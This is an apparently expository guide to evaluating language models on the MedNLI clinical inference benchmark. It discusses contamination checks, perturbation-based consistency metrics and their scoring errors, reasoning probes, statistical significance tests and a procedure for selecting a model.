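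The researchers also ran a completion probe on 180 questions, once naming the dataset and once not. The average overlap with the real text was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, but those questions may be easier. The top two models still got 88% to 89% of the questions they couldn't reconstruct right, so memorised questions can't account for most of their scores.

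Statistical tests look for traces in the probabilities a model assigns to text. The order test assumes that a model that has never seen a dataset should find its published order no more probable than a shuffled one. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared the published order with 10,000 shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / 10,001

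On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the test detected contamination in all five models examined. It found none in BLIP-2, an older general model used as a control. On another set, PathVQA, the test was positive for one of the models but also for BLIP-2, so Xu and colleagues attributed that result to how the file was arranged. Two other tests, both based on the probability a model assigned to each item, also flagged BLIP-2, and the researchers advise against relying on them alone.

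The order test could give a similar false alarm on MedNLI if the three pairs for a premise are next to each other in the file, because a repeated premise is easy to predict. A tester should therefore shuffle the groups of three rather than the individual pairs.

These tests also require token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signals can be weak in modern models, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, says that later training stages can erase them.

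Rewritten questions test whether a model depends on familiar wording. A lower score on reworded questions doesn't prove that it does, because rewording can also make a question harder or less clear. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) assumes that a model that reasons would lose nothing when 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, are reworded. Reversing a question's meaning gives stronger evidence. *LastingBench* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, gave its original answer to 40% of the questions on one test after researchers had changed them to contradict the originals.

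Fresh items, written after a model's training data ends, are the surest protection against contamination, but they may be easier or harder than the original items. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) gives a reason not to have a language model write them. NLI pairs written by language models have their own giveaway words, and classifiers that learn these words from one model's hypotheses can use them to label another's.

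The 2025 and 2026 studies found little sign that models had memorised medical exam questions, strong signs of memorisation for one public set of image questions, and clear memorisation of hospital notes by a model trained on them. Nobody appears to have run these tests on MedNLI's pairs.

### Checks to run before trusting a score

A tester can run the following checks on MedNLI, most of them in a day or two. PhysioNet's rules on where the text may be sent apply to all of them.

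| Check | How to run it | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search the model's documentation for MedNLI, MIMIC-III and medical instruction collections | MedNLI is listed, or the developer doesn't say |
| Premise removed | Ask for the likeliest label from the hypothesis alone, and don't allow "can't tell" | Accuracy above about 36%, more than luck would explain on 1,422 pairs |
| Premise swapped | Give each hypothesis another patient's premise | The model often keeps its original "entailment" or "contradiction" |
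| Hard-to-guess pairs | Train fastText on the hypotheses, then score the model on the test pairs fastText gets wrong | Accuracy far below the model's overall score |
| Disputed labels | Use pairs from the label audit where every clinician rejected MedNLI's label | The model agrees with MedNLI more often than with the clinicians |
| Second test set | Run MEDIQA 2019 with the same prompt | Accuracy more than three or four points lower |
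| Fresh pairs | Have other doctors write 300 pairs from new notes | Accuracy more than four or five points lower |

A high score with the premise removed shows that the model can guess the label, but not that it guesses when it has the premise. Swapping the premises tests whether it does. Some labels will still be correct after the swap, because a general statement can be true of many patients. McKenna and colleagues checked their swapped pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were still entailments. A clinician should therefore read about 50 of the swapped pairs to estimate how often the original label still holds.

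The last two checks help show whether a model has learned the writers' habits or memorised the pairs. According to PhysioNet, MEDIQA 2019 has the same writers as MedNLI, so a model that had learned only their habits should do about as well on it, while one that had memorised MedNLI's pairs should do worse. MEDIQA 2019 may also be harder, so the tester should run a model whose training data is known to exclude both sets for comparison. The fresh pairs have different writers, so a lower score on them could come from either problem. Running the hypothesis-only fastText on them will show whether the clues in MedNLI still work.

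A small leak of test pairs changes an accuracy score very little. If a model has memorised a share c of the test pairs and has an accuracy of a on the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)a. If the score is 0.90, accuracy on the rest is 0.89 when the model has memorised a tenth of the pairs and 0.80 when it has memorised half. The smaller leak would hardly affect a decision to use the model, but it could reverse the order of two models that are a percentage point apart.

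## Change the wording and see whether the answers hold

A model that labels a pair from memory, or from a telltale word, may keep its answer after someone edits the pair so that the correct label changes. Jullien and colleagues built the second NLI4CT competition, SemEval-2024 Task 2, around such edits. They turned the 500 test statements into 5,000 new ones and left the trial reports unchanged. ChatGPT wrote most of the edits, and people corrected them. The teams did not learn what the edits were until testing ended.

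The table shows five edits of the true statement that a trial's treatment lasts 14 days, with an imaginary model's answer to each. The model accepted the original.

| Edit | Edited statement | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | The treatment plan has a duration of 14 days | entailment | entailment |
| Convert a number | The treatment lasts 2 weeks | entailment | contradiction |
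| Add a definition | The original, after a sentence defining "lacks energy" | entailment | entailment |
| Reword to contradict | The treatment spans an entire year | contradiction | contradiction |
| Change a number | The treatment lasts 3 hours | contradiction | entailment |

Consistency is meant to be the share of meaning-preserving edits on which the model repeats its original answer. Faithfulness is meant to be the share of meaning-changing edits on which it changes its answer, counting only originals that it labelled correctly. If y_i is an original, x_i is an edited version and f is the model's answer (1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction), then over the N edits that count for each metric,

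Consistency = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |f(y_i) − f(x_i)|)

Faithfulness = (1/N) × Σ |f(y_i) − f(x_i)|

The imaginary model gives the same answer after two of the three edits that preserve meaning, so its consistency is 0.67. It changes its answer after one of the two edits that change meaning, so its faithfulness is 0.50. If it also accepted a false statement and a rewording of that statement, its consistency would rise to 0.75, because the metric doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

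### The published scores need correcting

The competition's scoring program did not follow the consistency formula. It compared each answer with the correct label, so the published "consistency" scores measured accuracy on the edited statements. The organisers explained the error in an official correction, *Erratum*, and rescored all 25 systems, six of which are shown in the table.

| System | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency, as published | Consistency, corrected |
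|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM (Mixtral) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| NYCU-NLP (SOLAR) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Edinburgh (GPT-4) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| iML (SciFive) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| IITK (Gemini Pro) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Concordia (BART) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The Concordia system now has the highest consistency in the competition and the lowest faithfulness. It evidently answered "entailment" to almost everything, which keeps its answers stable and gives an F1 close to the 0.667 it would get by always choosing that label. *CLaC at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Marks, Davari and Kosseim, 2024) describes other models from the same team that reached very high faithfulness but with lower F1.

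The faithfulness scores seem to have the same fault, although the correction says that the other metrics remain valid. The formula counts only edits to statements that a system originally got right, so the denominator, N, should differ between systems. But every faithfulness score in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Gema, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a whole number divided by 864, the total number of meaning-changing edits.

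One model, Meditron-7B, had a faithfulness of 0.96 but an F1 of only 0.20. With that F1, it accepted at most about 55 of the 250 true originals, so it can't have correctly switched from "entailment" to "contradiction" on 96% of the edits. It must have answered "contradiction" nearly every time. The published faithfulness is therefore best read as the share of the 864 false edited statements that a system rejected.

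The share of false edits a model rejects is still useful. GPT-4 rejected 819 of the 864. When Gema and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B to reason step by step, its F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.47, but the share of false edits it rejected rose from 13% to 59%. Choosing the prompt by F1 would have meant using the one with which the model accepts 87% of false edits.

### How closely the scores follow F1

Jullien and colleagues reported rank correlations between F1 and the two new metrics. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the systems in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Applying the same method to the corrected scores changes two of the results considerably.

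| Correlation of F1 with | Published | With corrected consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all 25 systems | 0.80 | about 0.45 |
| Faithfulness, all 25 systems | 0.62 | unchanged |
| Consistency, ten highest F1 scores | −0.12 | about 0 |
| Faithfulness, ten highest F1 scores | 0.32 | unchanged |

The published 0.80 was high because accuracy on reworded statements naturally rises with accuracy on the originals. The correlation between consistency and faithfulness falls even further, from 0.71 to about 0.1. According to the correction, the paper's overall conclusions stand. The main one does, since F1 is an even weaker guide to consistency than the published figure suggested.

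The results for the top ten systems are less informative, so they only weakly support Jullien and colleagues' suggestion that the best systems might owe their F1 more to faithfulness than to consistency. The ten F1 scores all lie between 0.75 and 0.80, and each is uncertain by several points because it comes from 500 statements, so their order is partly luck. With only ten systems, an observed correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

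The F1 scores of IITK and Concordia differ by only three points, but IITK rejected 90% of the false edits and Concordia rejected 3%. All these systems date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published comparable scores for the strongest models of 2026.

### Some edits don't do what they should

A wrong answer on an edited statement counts against the model only if the edit has the intended effect. The system described in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Liu and Thoma, 2024) tied for the highest F1. Its accuracy was 80% on reworded statements but 57% on statements with a definition added. One statement was about response rates in a breast cancer trial, and the text added to it defined a rare bladder tumour and included the claim that most tumours are benign. The system rejected the expanded statement in seven of ten attempts.

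The organisers count such definitions as harmless background because they are true. But NLI4CT otherwise follows the closed-world rule, which treats missing evidence as evidence against a statement. The trial report doesn't mention bladder tumours, so a model that applied the rule to every part of the statement would reject it. These edits make up 1,500 of the 4,136 that count towards consistency, so much of the apparent instability may come from an unclear rule.

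Number conversions cause a different problem because some are inexact. Liu and Thoma found "9 months" converted to "36 weeks", although nine months is about 39 weeks. Other errors came from the system itself, which got 34 converted statements wrong after getting the originals right. For 17 of those, the reasoning was fully correct in at least one of its ten attempts, so it could do the conversion, but not reliably.

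Some of the edits counted as preserving the meaning change it. The organisers wrote contradictory versions of the 250 false originals and labelled all of them "contradiction". That label may be wrong, because a statement that contradicts a false one can be true. If a report gives 14 days and the original statement says 3 hours, an edited version that says 14 days contradicts the original and is correct. Human reviewers may have removed such cases. Even where the label is right, the two statements make different claims, so a model that accepts one and rejects the other isn't inconsistent. These 912 edits make up 22% of those used to measure consistency.

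Liu and Thoma also compared a version of their system that gave only a label with one that reasoned first. Both had an F1 of 0.79. Reasoning raised the share of false edits rejected from 81% to 90%, but lowered accuracy on statements with added definitions from 66% to 58%. One likely explanation is that the reasoning version answered "contradiction" more often, so its gain in rejecting false edits may not come entirely from better understanding.

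### Testing the fact and the inference separately

Editing an item can show that a model's answer is unreliable, but not whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. Jullien and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in the 2025 test that includes the metformin case. They wrote templates for four families of reasoning and filled them in to make ten items per family. Six models answered each item ten times with a direct prompt and ten times with a step-by-step prompt.

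Each item came with two true-or-false probes. One stated the relevant fact and applied it correctly, and the other got it wrong. The averages below come from the published results for each model and prompt.

| Family | What the model has to do | Accuracy on inferences | Accuracy on probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Tell an outcome after treatment from an effect of treatment | 0.46 | 0.93 |
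| Compositional grounding | Judge drug, dose, diagnosis and patient together | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Epistemic verification | Weigh the evidence against what a clinician asserted | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Risk state abstraction | Weigh how likely and how serious an outcome is | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The mean of the four inference averages is 0.21, slightly below the paper's 0.25. The probes average 0.92, as published.

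In the metformin case, the patient's kidney filtration rate (eGFR) is 25, and the three expected benefits in the statement are better blood sugar, lower cardiovascular risk and kidney protection. To reach the expected answer, a model has to:

1. recognise that an eGFR below 30 means severe kidney disease
2. recall that metformin is contraindicated at that level
3. conclude that this treatment is unsafe for this patient
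4. infer that the promised benefits are therefore contradicted.

The models consistently agreed with the true probe, which covers the first three steps. On the inference itself, the answer was "contradiction" in one reply, which gave the danger as the reason, and "neutral" in the reply described earlier, which missed the danger.

The label "neutral" is still defensible. The study's strict definition of a contradiction would require the premise to rule out the first benefit, but metformin can lower blood sugar even in a patient for whom it is unsafe. The premise also leaves the other two benefits open. The fourth step therefore depends on a convention that an unsafe treatment can't be "expected" to help, and the probe doesn't test whether a model has learned that convention.

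### What a score below chance suggests

The models scored well below the one-third expected from guessing, and when prompted with the same item repeatedly, they mostly gave the same wrong label. Their errors were therefore systematic, and could come from bad reasoning, as Jullien and colleagues believe, or from applying the labels differently from the answer key.

The templates give reason to suspect the labels. Under the templates, every causal and compositional item is a contradiction, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would get at least half of the test right. Yet the best model average was 0.285, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 scored zero on both the compositional and risk items. Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model and the weakest on the probes, had the highest scores on risk.

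The paper is also inconsistent about the causal items. In one, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, with no comparison group, and the statement is that the drug speeds up healing. The template's label for this item is not "neutral", but the discussion of results describes a "neutral" reply as correct. If the scoring followed the template, the models lost marks for answers that the researchers considered correct.

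This can't explain the whole result. Even if every model had scored 100% on the causal items, the overall mean would have been only about 0.35.

The other families also have labelling problems, and two of them apply opposite standards. In the risk item about a possible kidney infection, the correct answer depends on treating pneumonia as unlikely but not ruled out. In an epistemic item from the follow-up study, a man has chest discomfort after meals and a normal endoscopy, and his physician diagnoses a heart attack without cardiac tests. The label given for the statement that he has had a heart attack is "contradiction". But a normal endoscopy doesn't rule out a heart attack, so by the first item's standard the label should be "neutral".

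Another risk item describes a 52-year-old man with months of nasal congestion, tiredness and muscle pain. According to the key, it follows that he needs urgent outpatient evaluation, because he might have a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Many doctors would want to see him soon, but they could reasonably disagree about whether it is "definitely true" that he needs urgent evaluation.

Some replies were wrong under any convention, such as one that ranked injection-site pain as a greater risk than heart attacks. The study therefore shows that these models sometimes failed to use facts they could recognise. With 40 items and a disputed answer key, it can't show how often they did so. It also can't support the conclusion that language models lack the internal representations needed for such reasoning, because it examined only their answers.

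### CARENLI and the effect of stating the rules

The same group's next study gives the strongest evidence against that larger conclusion. Jullien and colleagues doubled the test to 80 items and built CARENLI, which sorts pairs by the reasoning they require. Its first prompt assigns each pair to one of the four families, and the second applies that family's written procedure. The third checks the facts and the procedure, and the fourth makes corrections. The table compares CARENLI with an ordinary step-by-step prompt for two of the four models tested.

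| Family | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CARENLI | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, CARENLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 67.7% | 98.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Compositional | 8.0% | 48.0% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| Epistemic | 24.5% | 79.7% | 32.0% | 72.0% |
| Risk | 30.5% | 81.2% | 31.2% | 70.7% |

The models had not changed, so their earlier scores can't have been the limit of what they could do. The researchers accept this and conclude that models can follow the expected reasoning when a prompt lays it out.

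But the procedures also contain the test's labelling rules. Under the causal procedure, an unsupported causal claim counts as a contradiction, and under the compositional one, so does a claim that an unsafe treatment is beneficial. A model given these rules would score higher even if it reasoned no better. On epistemic items, models still reached 68% to 75% accuracy with prompts written for another family, compared with 21% to 32% with ordinary prompts. This would be surprising if the gain came mainly from matching the procedure to the problem.

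Some of the improvement does look like better reasoning. One premise describes an elderly leukaemia patient who receives 120 mg/m² of the drug fludarabine every day for 14 days. The usual course is 25 mg/m² a day for five days, so the total dose is more than 13 times the usual one. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek R1 answered "entailment", on the grounds that fludarabine is used for this leukaemia and so the treatment should help. That answer is wrong under any labelling rule. With the compositional procedure, the model compared the doses and rejected the claim.

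The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to the first step, choosing the family. DeepSeek's results on compositional items support this, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 90% when they supplied the right family. But the explanation doesn't fit Gemini, which had already recognised the family for 92% of those items and whose accuracy rose only to 60%. On risk items, supplying the right family lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.7% to 35.0%. The published tables don't help explain this, because every cell gives the same figure for the checker's accuracy as for accuracy before correction, which suggests a copying error.

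To separate the two explanations, a tester could give a model the labelling rules in an ordinary prompt, without the procedures or the checking steps, and see how much of the gain remains. Two clinicians should also label the items without seeing the answer key.

Nobody appears to have repeated either study with models from 2026. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (2026) separated biomedical questions that depend on reasoning from those that depend on knowledge, and found that models' performance declined most on the reasoning-heavy ones. Training on such questions, including examples with adversarial reasoning, improved accuracy and robustness. Like CARENLI, this suggests that developers can reduce the weakness.

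### Other ways to disturb an answer

Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. Accuracy fell by 26.5 points for Claude 3.5 and 36.8 points for GPT-4o. The experiment doesn't fully support the headline, because the edited questions may be harder for doctors too. A model can answer the original question by recognising one good option, but it has to reject every other option in the edited version.

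Rewording the patient's description is closer to what happens in a clinic. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) does this for clinical models and uses NLI models to check that each rewording preserves the original meaning, which saves a great deal of human checking. But when the model being tested is also an NLI model, the checker may make the same errors on the same phrases and pass a rewording that changes the meaning, so a clinician still needs to read a sample.

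Deleting text tests whether an answer depends on the evidence a model cites. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removes a clinical concept from the text and records whether the answer changes, because a model might answer correctly and consistently while citing findings that had no influence on its answer. An unchanged answer isn't always a bad sign, though, because the remaining text may be enough to support it.

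### Editing MedNLI pairs

A tester can apply the same methods to MedNLI, where the edits are short enough to write by hand. In the pair about the white cell count (WBC), the hypothesis is "WBC slightly elevated", and these edits change only the premise.

| Edit | Edited premise | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | WBC 12, Hct 41 | entailment |
| Expand an abbreviation | White cell count 12, Hct 41 | entailment |
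| Change the value | WBC 8, Hct 41 | contradiction |
| Delete the value | Hct 41 | neutral |

The competition changed the hypothesis, but changing the premise instead has an advantage. The hypothesis stays the same while its correct label changes, so its wording can't reveal the answer.

The competition's formulas need adjusting for three labels. Suppose a model switches from "entailment" to "neutral" when the count drops to 8. The new label is wrong because a count of 8 is normal. The tester should therefore count a meaning-changing edit as a success only if the model gives the new correct label.

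The most useful figure is the share of pairs for which the model labels the original and all its edits correctly. A program that always gives the same label is perfectly consistent, but it scores zero on this measure if every pair has at least one edit that changes the correct label. A hundred pairs with three edits each are enough to reveal a serious weakness, although a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points. Two clinicians should label the edits before the test and discard any they disagree on. Edited pairs contain text from patients' notes, so PhysioNet's rules apply to any language model used to write them or tested on them.

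## Compare models and decide whether a difference is real

Good models tend to score within a few points of each other on MedNLI. *HealMed*, from August 2026, tested fourteen models on the same 150 MedNLI pairs in English and eight other languages. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of those models in English and four of the other languages. The last column gives their accuracy on 75 English questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions.

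| Model | English | Spanish | Thai | Swahili | Zulu | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3 | 88.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 76.7 | 94.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 88.0 |
| o4-mini | 90.7 | 87.3 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 98.7 |
| MediPhi | 86.0 | 83.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 92.0 |

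MediPhi, with only 3.8 billion parameters, performs about as well as GPT-5.4 in English and Spanish but far worse in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. On the exam questions, MediPhi got 44 of 75 right and GPT-5.4 got 69. The two models clearly differ in ability, although English MedNLI doesn't distinguish them. Claude Sonnet 5 ties for first place on English MedNLI but has the lowest MedQA score of the five large commercial models.

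The top MedNLI scores have also moved closer together. Romanov and Shivade's best model reached 73.5% in 2018, later fine-tuned models such as SciFive reached about 86.6%, and BioClinRoBERTa reached 90.0% in the 2023 comparison. The best score in HealMed is only 1.3 points higher than BioClinRoBERTa's, a difference of two pairs out of 150.

### Where MediPhi's score comes from

*A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (Corbeil, Dada and colleagues, 2025) lists neither MedNLI nor MIMIC-III among MediPhi's training data. The list doesn't cover the earlier training of Phi-3.5 mini, the general Microsoft model that MediPhi was built from, so training on MedNLI could still explain why MediPhi did well in English. The researchers trained separate copies of Phi-3.5 mini on research papers, clinical documents, medical codes, guidelines and medical Wikipedia articles, then merged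 the copies by combining their weights. The clinical documents were published case reports, synthetic notes and conversations, and a public collection of sample records.

MediPhi did get some preparation for NLI. A search program chose how to combine the copies by trying up to 500 mixtures and scoring each on questions written by GPT-4o, some of them about clinical NLI. A later version, MediPhi-Instruct, was also trained on 14 types of synthetic instructions, including textual entailment, another name for NLI.

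Corbeil and colleagues chose among three merging methods by comparing results on twelve benchmarks, including MedNLI. Choosing a model by its test scores usually inflates those scores, but it can't have raised the MedNLI score much, because the merged model scored 66.9%, compared with 66.6% for Phi-3.5 mini.

That 66.9% is 19 points below the 86.0% (129 of 150 pairs) in HealMed. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, a third study, reports 74.0% for MediPhi on 1,417 of the 1,422 test pairs. If MediPhi's true accuracy is 74%, the chance of it getting at least 129 of 150 randomly chosen pairs right is below one in a thousand. HealMed's 150 pairs don't seem much easier than the rest, since the seven other models tested in both HealMed and the third study averaged only about two points higher in HealMed.

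The more likely causes are the prompt, the parser and the version of the model. Corbeil and colleagues describe several versions, while the two later studies list the model only as "MediPhi". Those two studies' scores differ by 12 points, twice the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Scores from different papers therefore shouldn't go into one ranking, even when they come from the same test.

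### When the smaller model wins

The larger study ran 56 models five times each on its benchmark, GlobMed-Bench. The best English MedNLI score was 88.8%, from o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini averaged 84.84%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o at 81.75%. Among OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5-mini also averaged higher than GPT-5, at 88.56% against 86.35%, with reasoning set to the minimum for both.

The larger models did better on other tests. On English translations of HeadQA, a set of Spanish healthcare exam questions, GPT-4o scored about 88% and GPT-4o-mini about 83%. GPT-4o evidently has more medical knowledge, so its lower MedNLI score may come from how it uses the labels. It might, for example, answer "neutral" where MedNLI's doctors considered a conclusion safe enough to call entailment. A confusion matrix for each model would show whether this happens, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

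Before looking for an explanation, though, a tester should check that the difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Calculate the margin of error

The test pairs are a sample of all the pairs that the doctors could have written. If a model gets a share p of n pairs right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy near 89%, the margin of error is 5.0 points with 150 pairs and 1.6 points with 1,422. A model that scores 89% on HealMed's sample could plausibly have a true accuracy from 84% to 94%, a range that includes the English scores of all six models in the table.

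The formula assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. But MedNLI has three pairs per premise, and a model that misreads an abbreviation in the premise may get all three wrong. If errors on the same premise have a correlation of r, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 2r). With r = 0.2, the margin for the full test rises from 1.6 to 1.9 points. A tester can allow for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing 474 premises at random with replacement, keeping each one's three pairs together, and recalculating the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these accuracies gives the interval.

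Running the model again doesn't reduce this margin, because the pairs stay the same. In GlobMed-Bench, the standard deviation across five English runs was 0.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.1 points for GPT-4o. Averaging the runs removes much of that variation. But the study's p-values also come from comparing repeated runs, so they mainly indicate whether a difference would appear again on the same questions, and are much weaker evidence that it would appear on new ones.

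### Compare the models pair by pair

Two models' margins of error can overlap even when one model is clearly better. If both models answered the same pairs, the tester can use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Let b be the number of pairs that only model A got right, and c the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these b + c pairs is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

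p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the b + c pairs. If b equals c, p is 1.

Gemini 3 Flash got 137 of HealMed's English pairs right and GPT-5.4 got 128. The table shows three ways their answers could have overlapped.

| Both right | Only Gemini right | Only GPT-5.4 right | Both wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
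| 115 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 122 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 0.004 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the evidence is very different. Equally good models would produce a gap this large about one time in 13 with a split of 15 to 6, but only one time in 256 with a split of 9 to 0. If a paper reports accuracies without the models' answers to each pair, readers can't tell which row applies. The file of pair IDs and labels recommended earlier would let them check.

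Sometimes the accuracies alone are enough to judge whether a difference is real. GPT-4o-mini made about 215 errors in a typical run of GlobMed-Bench and GPT-4o made about 259. If they shared no errors, they would disagree on 474 pairs, and McNemar's test would give a p-value just under 0.05. If they shared 100 errors, they would disagree on 274 pairs, and the p-value would fall to about 0.01. Any overlap strengthens the evidence, so GPT-4o-mini's lead on these pairs is probably not due to chance. That lead still doesn't make it the better medical model, as the exam questions show.

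### How small a difference the test can detect

Before running a comparison, it is worth checking whether the test is large enough. If d is the share of pairs on which only one model is right, the smallest true difference that McNemar's test will detect about 80% of the time is roughly

difference = 2.8 × √(d/n)

If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the pairs, the smallest detectable difference is 7.2 points with 150 pairs and 2.3 points with MedNLI's full test set. Detecting a one-point difference would require about 7,800 pairs, more than five times the size of the test set. A non-significant result on 150 pairs therefore doesn't show that two models are equally good.

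Testing many pairs of models also makes it likely that some differences will look real by chance. Fourteen models can be compared in 91 ways, and even if all of them were equally good, we would expect about four or five of those comparisons to give a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. If we compare Gemini 3 Flash with each of the other thirteen models, the threshold becomes 0.05/13, or 0.0038. Even the 9-to-0 split against GPT-5.4, with a p-value of 0.0039, narrowly misses it.

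It is better to plan fewer comparisons. A hospital that already uses one model and is considering two replacements needs only two tests.

### Translations don't add independent evidence

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 tied in English, but Sonnet scored higher in all eight of HealMed's other languages. These eight results are not independent, because the languages share the same 150 pairs. If Sonnet handles a few pairs better, it may gain from them in every language. The probability that one of two equally good models would score higher in all eight languages is 0.008 only if each language is an independent test, so that figure doesn't apply here.

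A sounder method is to count how many languages each model got right for each pair, then bootstrap the 150 pairs, keeping all nine versions of a pair together. This shows whether Sonnet's lead depends on a handful of pairs.

Translation quality also affects comparisons between languages. HealMed compared scores on machine translations with scores on versions that two medical experts had checked and revised. On MedNLI, the expert revisions raised average accuracy by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 points in Swahili. A hospital that tested a model on an unchecked machine translation could wrongly blame the model for a gap of that size.

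Some scores are so low that many of the replies probably contained no valid label. In GlobMed-Bench, MediPhi scored 18.2% in Swahili and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 10.0% in Wolof. A model that understood nothing but always gave a label would normally do better. In HealMed, MediPhi scored 38% in Thai and Swahili, which is close to chance, so it seems to have given valid answers without understanding much. Reporting the share of valid replies in each language would distinguish invalid replies from poor understanding.

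A clinic should use the results for the language of its own notes. Weakness in Zulu would lower a model's average over nine languages, even though it doesn't matter to a clinic that writes only in Spanish.

### Expect the winner's score to fall

Picking the best of several models inflates the winner's score for the same reason as picking the best of several prompts: part of the lead is luck, which won't carry over to new pairs. If k models have the same true accuracy, the best score will exceed it by about

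excess = e_k × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here e_k is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.70 for 14 and 2.29 for 56. The correlation ρ measures how consistently the models get the same pairs right and wrong. If they all get exactly the same pairs right, luck can't make one score higher than another. The table gives the excess in percentage points for a true accuracy of 89% and a correlation of 0.5.

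| Candidates | 150 pairs | 1,422 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 56 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Trying four prompts on each of fourteen models gives 56 combinations to choose from. On 150 pairs, the best combination could score 93% even if all of them had a true accuracy of 89%. This overestimate is smaller when the combinations differ widely in quality, because the weak ones are unlikely to score highest by luck.

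The MediPhi project shows how much a reported gain can depend on which model is chosen. Corbeil and colleagues published MedNLI scores for nine adapted versions of Phi-3.5 mini, including copies trained on particular kinds of text. The scores range from 66.9% for the merged model, which they named MediPhi, to 72.8% for the copy trained on Wikipedia. If they had published only the highest score, it would have looked like a gain of six points over Phi-3.5 mini.

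As with prompts, the remedy is to choose the model on the development pairs and measure it on the test set. If the tester also uses the test set to choose the model, the final score needs to come from a different set. MEDIQA 2019 is the obvious choice, although with only 405 pairs its margin of error is about three points.

### A procedure for choosing a model

MedNLI is more useful for removing weak models than for ranking strong ones. A model that often misjudges single sentences, even when the relevant ones have been preselected, is unlikely to handle a whole record well, but success on single sentences doesn't show that it will. The procedure below therefore uses MedNLI only to exclude weak models.

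1. Before running anything, set a minimum accuracy and a maximum share of contradictions that a model may label "entailment". For a summary checker, these might be 80% and 5%.
2. Tune a prompt for each model and check the parser on the development pairs, as described earlier.
3. Run each model on all 1,422 test pairs and save its label for every pair.
4. Exclude a model if its whole 95% interval is on the wrong side of either limit. With a minimum of 80%, this removes models that score below about 78%.
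5. Treat the remaining models as tied, and choose among them with the clinic's own documents, taking cost and privacy into account.

The minimum is a judgement, and a clinic could defend 75% or 85% just as well. It matters more that the clinic sets the minimum before seeing the scores, because afterwards it could easily change it to keep a model it favours.

Whether step 4 excludes any models depends on the sample size. The lowest English score among the fourteen models in HealMed was 75.3%, from Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode. With 150 pairs, the interval for that score reaches up to 82%, so a minimum of 80% would not exclude even this model. On the full test set, the same score would have an upper limit of about 78%, and the model would be excluded.

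MediPhi is an example of why step 2 has to come first. It scored 74.0% in GlobMed-Bench, which would exclude it, but 86.0% in HealMed, which would keep it under consideration. A hospital that wants a small model to run on its own computers should find out which set-up produced the higher score before rejecting MediPhi.

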